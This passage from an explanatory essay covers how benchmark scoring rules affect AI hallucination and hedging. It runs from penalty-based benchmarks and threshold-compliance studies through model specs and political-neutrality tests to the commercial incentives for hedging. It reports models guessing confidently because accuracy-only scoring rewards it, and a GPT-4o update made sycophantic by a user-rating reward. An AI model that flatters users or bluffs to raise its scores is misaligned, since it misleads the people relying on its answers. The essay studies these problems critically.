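| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. This must be a slip, since its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, as in Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues further suggest stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. They also suggest changing the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate tests of hallucination won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

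In a test of the idea, four models took the 4,326-question SimpleQA benchmark with and without a simple safeguard, which had the model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. In each cell below, the first score is without the safeguard and the second is with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
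| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for every model, but deducting a point for each error would reverse that decision in every case. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* presents this as a case for open rubrics. But the penalty favoured the safeguard whether or not the models knew about it, so the results support penalising errors more clearly than they support telling models about the penalty. Telling them did help models without the safeguard, especially Grok 4 and GPT-5.

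The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but still not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

A model might abstain more because the instructions mention abstaining, without comparing its confidence with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

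At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference to how often they abstained. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, although the rule requires them to abstain more. Some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one.

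Moon also removed the need for the models to judge their own confidence. The prompt gave a possible answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, and the model only had to decide whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Poor estimates of their own confidence therefore can't fully explain why the models failed to follow the rule.

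Larger models may do better, since the four in the *Nature* study responded to the threshold. Training may also help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to adapt their decisions to a stated threshold, which an earlier method had failed to do. In Moon's own attempt, a model trained on some thresholds did not follow new ones consistently.

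Even a model that follows the rule perfectly may not know when to answer outside a test, because users seldom say how confident it should be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore keeps the rule hidden when it tests commercial products that search a set of documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for an error, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more, and it measures how readily the products abstain by default. This is closer to what users experience, though a fair objection is that the products were not told how heavily errors would be penalised.

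Another limitation is that the rule recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An answer such as "Probably 1987, but check the date" may be more useful than an unhedged guess or "I don't know", but a grader has to put it in one of the three groups. If the grader treats it as an ordinary answer, a developer gains nothing by training the model to include the hedge. Like calibration rewards, the rule doesn't work for questions of value.

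### Current results on a benchmark that penalises errors

Some benchmarks already penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The benchmark adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and does neither for an abstention, then puts the total on a scale from −100 to 100. This is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50%, because answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

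In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. When they didn't answer correctly, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 81%; otherwise they abstained or answered partially. GPT-5 therefore got about 49% of all the questions wrong, which implies a score of about −10. Only three models scored above 0, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Scores then rose quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page later listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version aren't comparable with the old ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

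Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version but only the third-highest score. We can estimate from the published figures how it and the top-scoring model would do on 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

(The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Gemini gives about nine fewer right answers than Claude but 17 fewer wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Claude, because it more often gives them something correct to start from.

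A model can have a low rate of wrong answers without being useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the old version, at 1%. A model can achieve this by declining nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, but it would score close to 0 if it also gave few right answers.

Kalai and colleagues worried that separate tests of hallucination would have little influence next to the main leaderboards. Artificial Analysis now includes one such test in its main index of model quality. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding wrong answers another 5%.

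These weights can discourage guessing. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 40. If it instead guesses on ten of those 40 and gets five right, its accuracy rises by 5 points, which adds 0.5 to the index. But it has now given wrong answers to 5 (14%) of the 35 questions it didn't get right, which subtracts 0.7. Seven correct guesses would have raised the index overall. Another 10% of the index still rewards guessing, because it comes from a set of very hard exam questions where only a correct first answer counts.

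### From search results to a single answer

A traditional search engine shows a page of links for the reader to choose from. Long before chatbots, search engines began placing a short answer in a box above the links. Voice assistants usually read out only one answer, since few people want to listen to a long list.

Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020), in *The Dilemma of the Direct Answer*, describe direct answers as a trade-off between convenience and diligence. A direct answer saves users from reading the documents but makes them less likely to notice that the documents disagree. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, object to replacing search engines with language models partly because people search to learn what there is to know about a subject and to compare sources, as well as to find facts. That is difficult when a system has already combined the sources into one text.

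Chatbots give a single answer because they are modelled on conversation. Swoopes and colleagues point out that most chatbots imitate a person typing a reply, which hides the fact that the same model could have written many different replies. They suggest that a user who sees one definitive-looking reply may assume the system is certain and the question has only one correct answer. Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, was an exception because it could offer three drafts of a reply.

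Several draft answers take more computing power to produce and longer to read than one, and most differences between them are harmless changes of wording. These are good reasons to show a single answer, but the claim that they motivate companies is an inference. Users may not insist on a single answer, since people were just as satisfied with their searches when researchers hid Google's AI summaries.

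A single answer can contain a hedge or several viewpoints, but whether it does depends on the model. On a page of links, a reader can see that two newspapers disagree even if the search engine hasn't detected the disagreement, whereas a chatbot's reply shows her the disagreement only if the model includes it.

### What developers ask their models to do

In their published rules, developers generally ask their models for more doubt and balance than the benchmarks reward. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out in May 2024 how its models should behave, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues reduce this ranking to right answers, no answer and wrong answers, and criticise it as vague because it gives no numbers.

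The best strategy depends heavily on how many points each outcome earns. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. For a model that is 70% sure, a confident answer earns 2.8 points on average, a hedged one 2.4 and no answer 2, so the model should leave out the hedge. When the point values are evenly spaced like this, hedging is never the single best choice. A model should answer confidently when it is more than 50% sure and abstain when it is less sure than that.

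If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of scoring 0, the same model's expected score for a confident answer falls to 1.6 points. Hedging then becomes the best choice, as it is for any confidence between 50% and 83%. Two developers could therefore follow the same ranking and build one model that hedges constantly and another that never does.

In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also warns against deliberately vague answers meant only to avoid controversy. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, but not present a settled fact as open for the sake of balance. This matches the distinction between hedging on facts and giving both sides on questions of values.

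Users' reactions can work against such rules. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, a few days after releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. The following month, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

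This evidence is unusually direct because the company itself named user feedback as a cause. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The account is also about flattery, and the idea that thumbs-up ratings would remove hedges in the same way is only an inference. It is a reasonable one, since the reward models that researchers have tested gave hedged answers lower scores.

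### Political neutrality as a requirement

In July 2025, the White House ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order therefore gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to hedge some answers, whatever ordinary users prefer.

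Stray and colleagues write that AI companies reacted to the order by tuning their models with various neutrality tests. The timing fits, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published such tests in the autumn of 2025. But the order may not have been the cause, because both companies already had rules on political balance and people were complaining about left-leaning chatbots before it was issued.

Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays arguing for and against a policy. Another model judges whether the two replies are equally helpful. A model can do well by writing two persuasive one-sided essays, so the test measures equal treatment of users more than balance within an answer.

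Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests because important details of the method are unclear and terms such as "bias" and "balance" aren't rigorously defined. They also object that the tests measure only a general liberal or conservative slant, not people's positions on each issue. Their strongest objection is that the tests don't include people's opinions of the answers. If a language model grades the answers and has the same political assumptions as the model that wrote them, the grading may not detect a slant that half of the public would notice.

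### The commercial case for and against hedging

A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has reasons both for and against hedging. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system. But in the survey experiment on confidence cues, trust fell sharply when people learned that an answer was wrong, and it fell somewhat more if the chatbot had sounded confident. Balance on political questions may harm a company less than hedging does, because people approved of balanced answers almost as much as they approved of answers that took their side.

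Whether hedging doubtful answers preserves more goodwill depends on how often users discover errors. Suppose a system gives 20 doubtful answers, of which 8 are wrong. The company loses one unit of goodwill for each hedge and ten for each error that a user discovers in an unhedged answer. For simplicity, assume that users forgive errors in hedged answers. Hedging all 20 answers loses 20 units. Hedging none loses 80 units if users discover all 8 errors, but only 10 if they discover one. Hedging therefore preserves more goodwill when users discover more than a quarter of the errors.

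A programmer usually discovers a mistake as soon as the code fails to run, so a company that sells a coding assistant has good reason to admit doubt about its answers. A company gains less from hedging advice on vitamins, where errors usually stay hidden, even though users need the hedge more.
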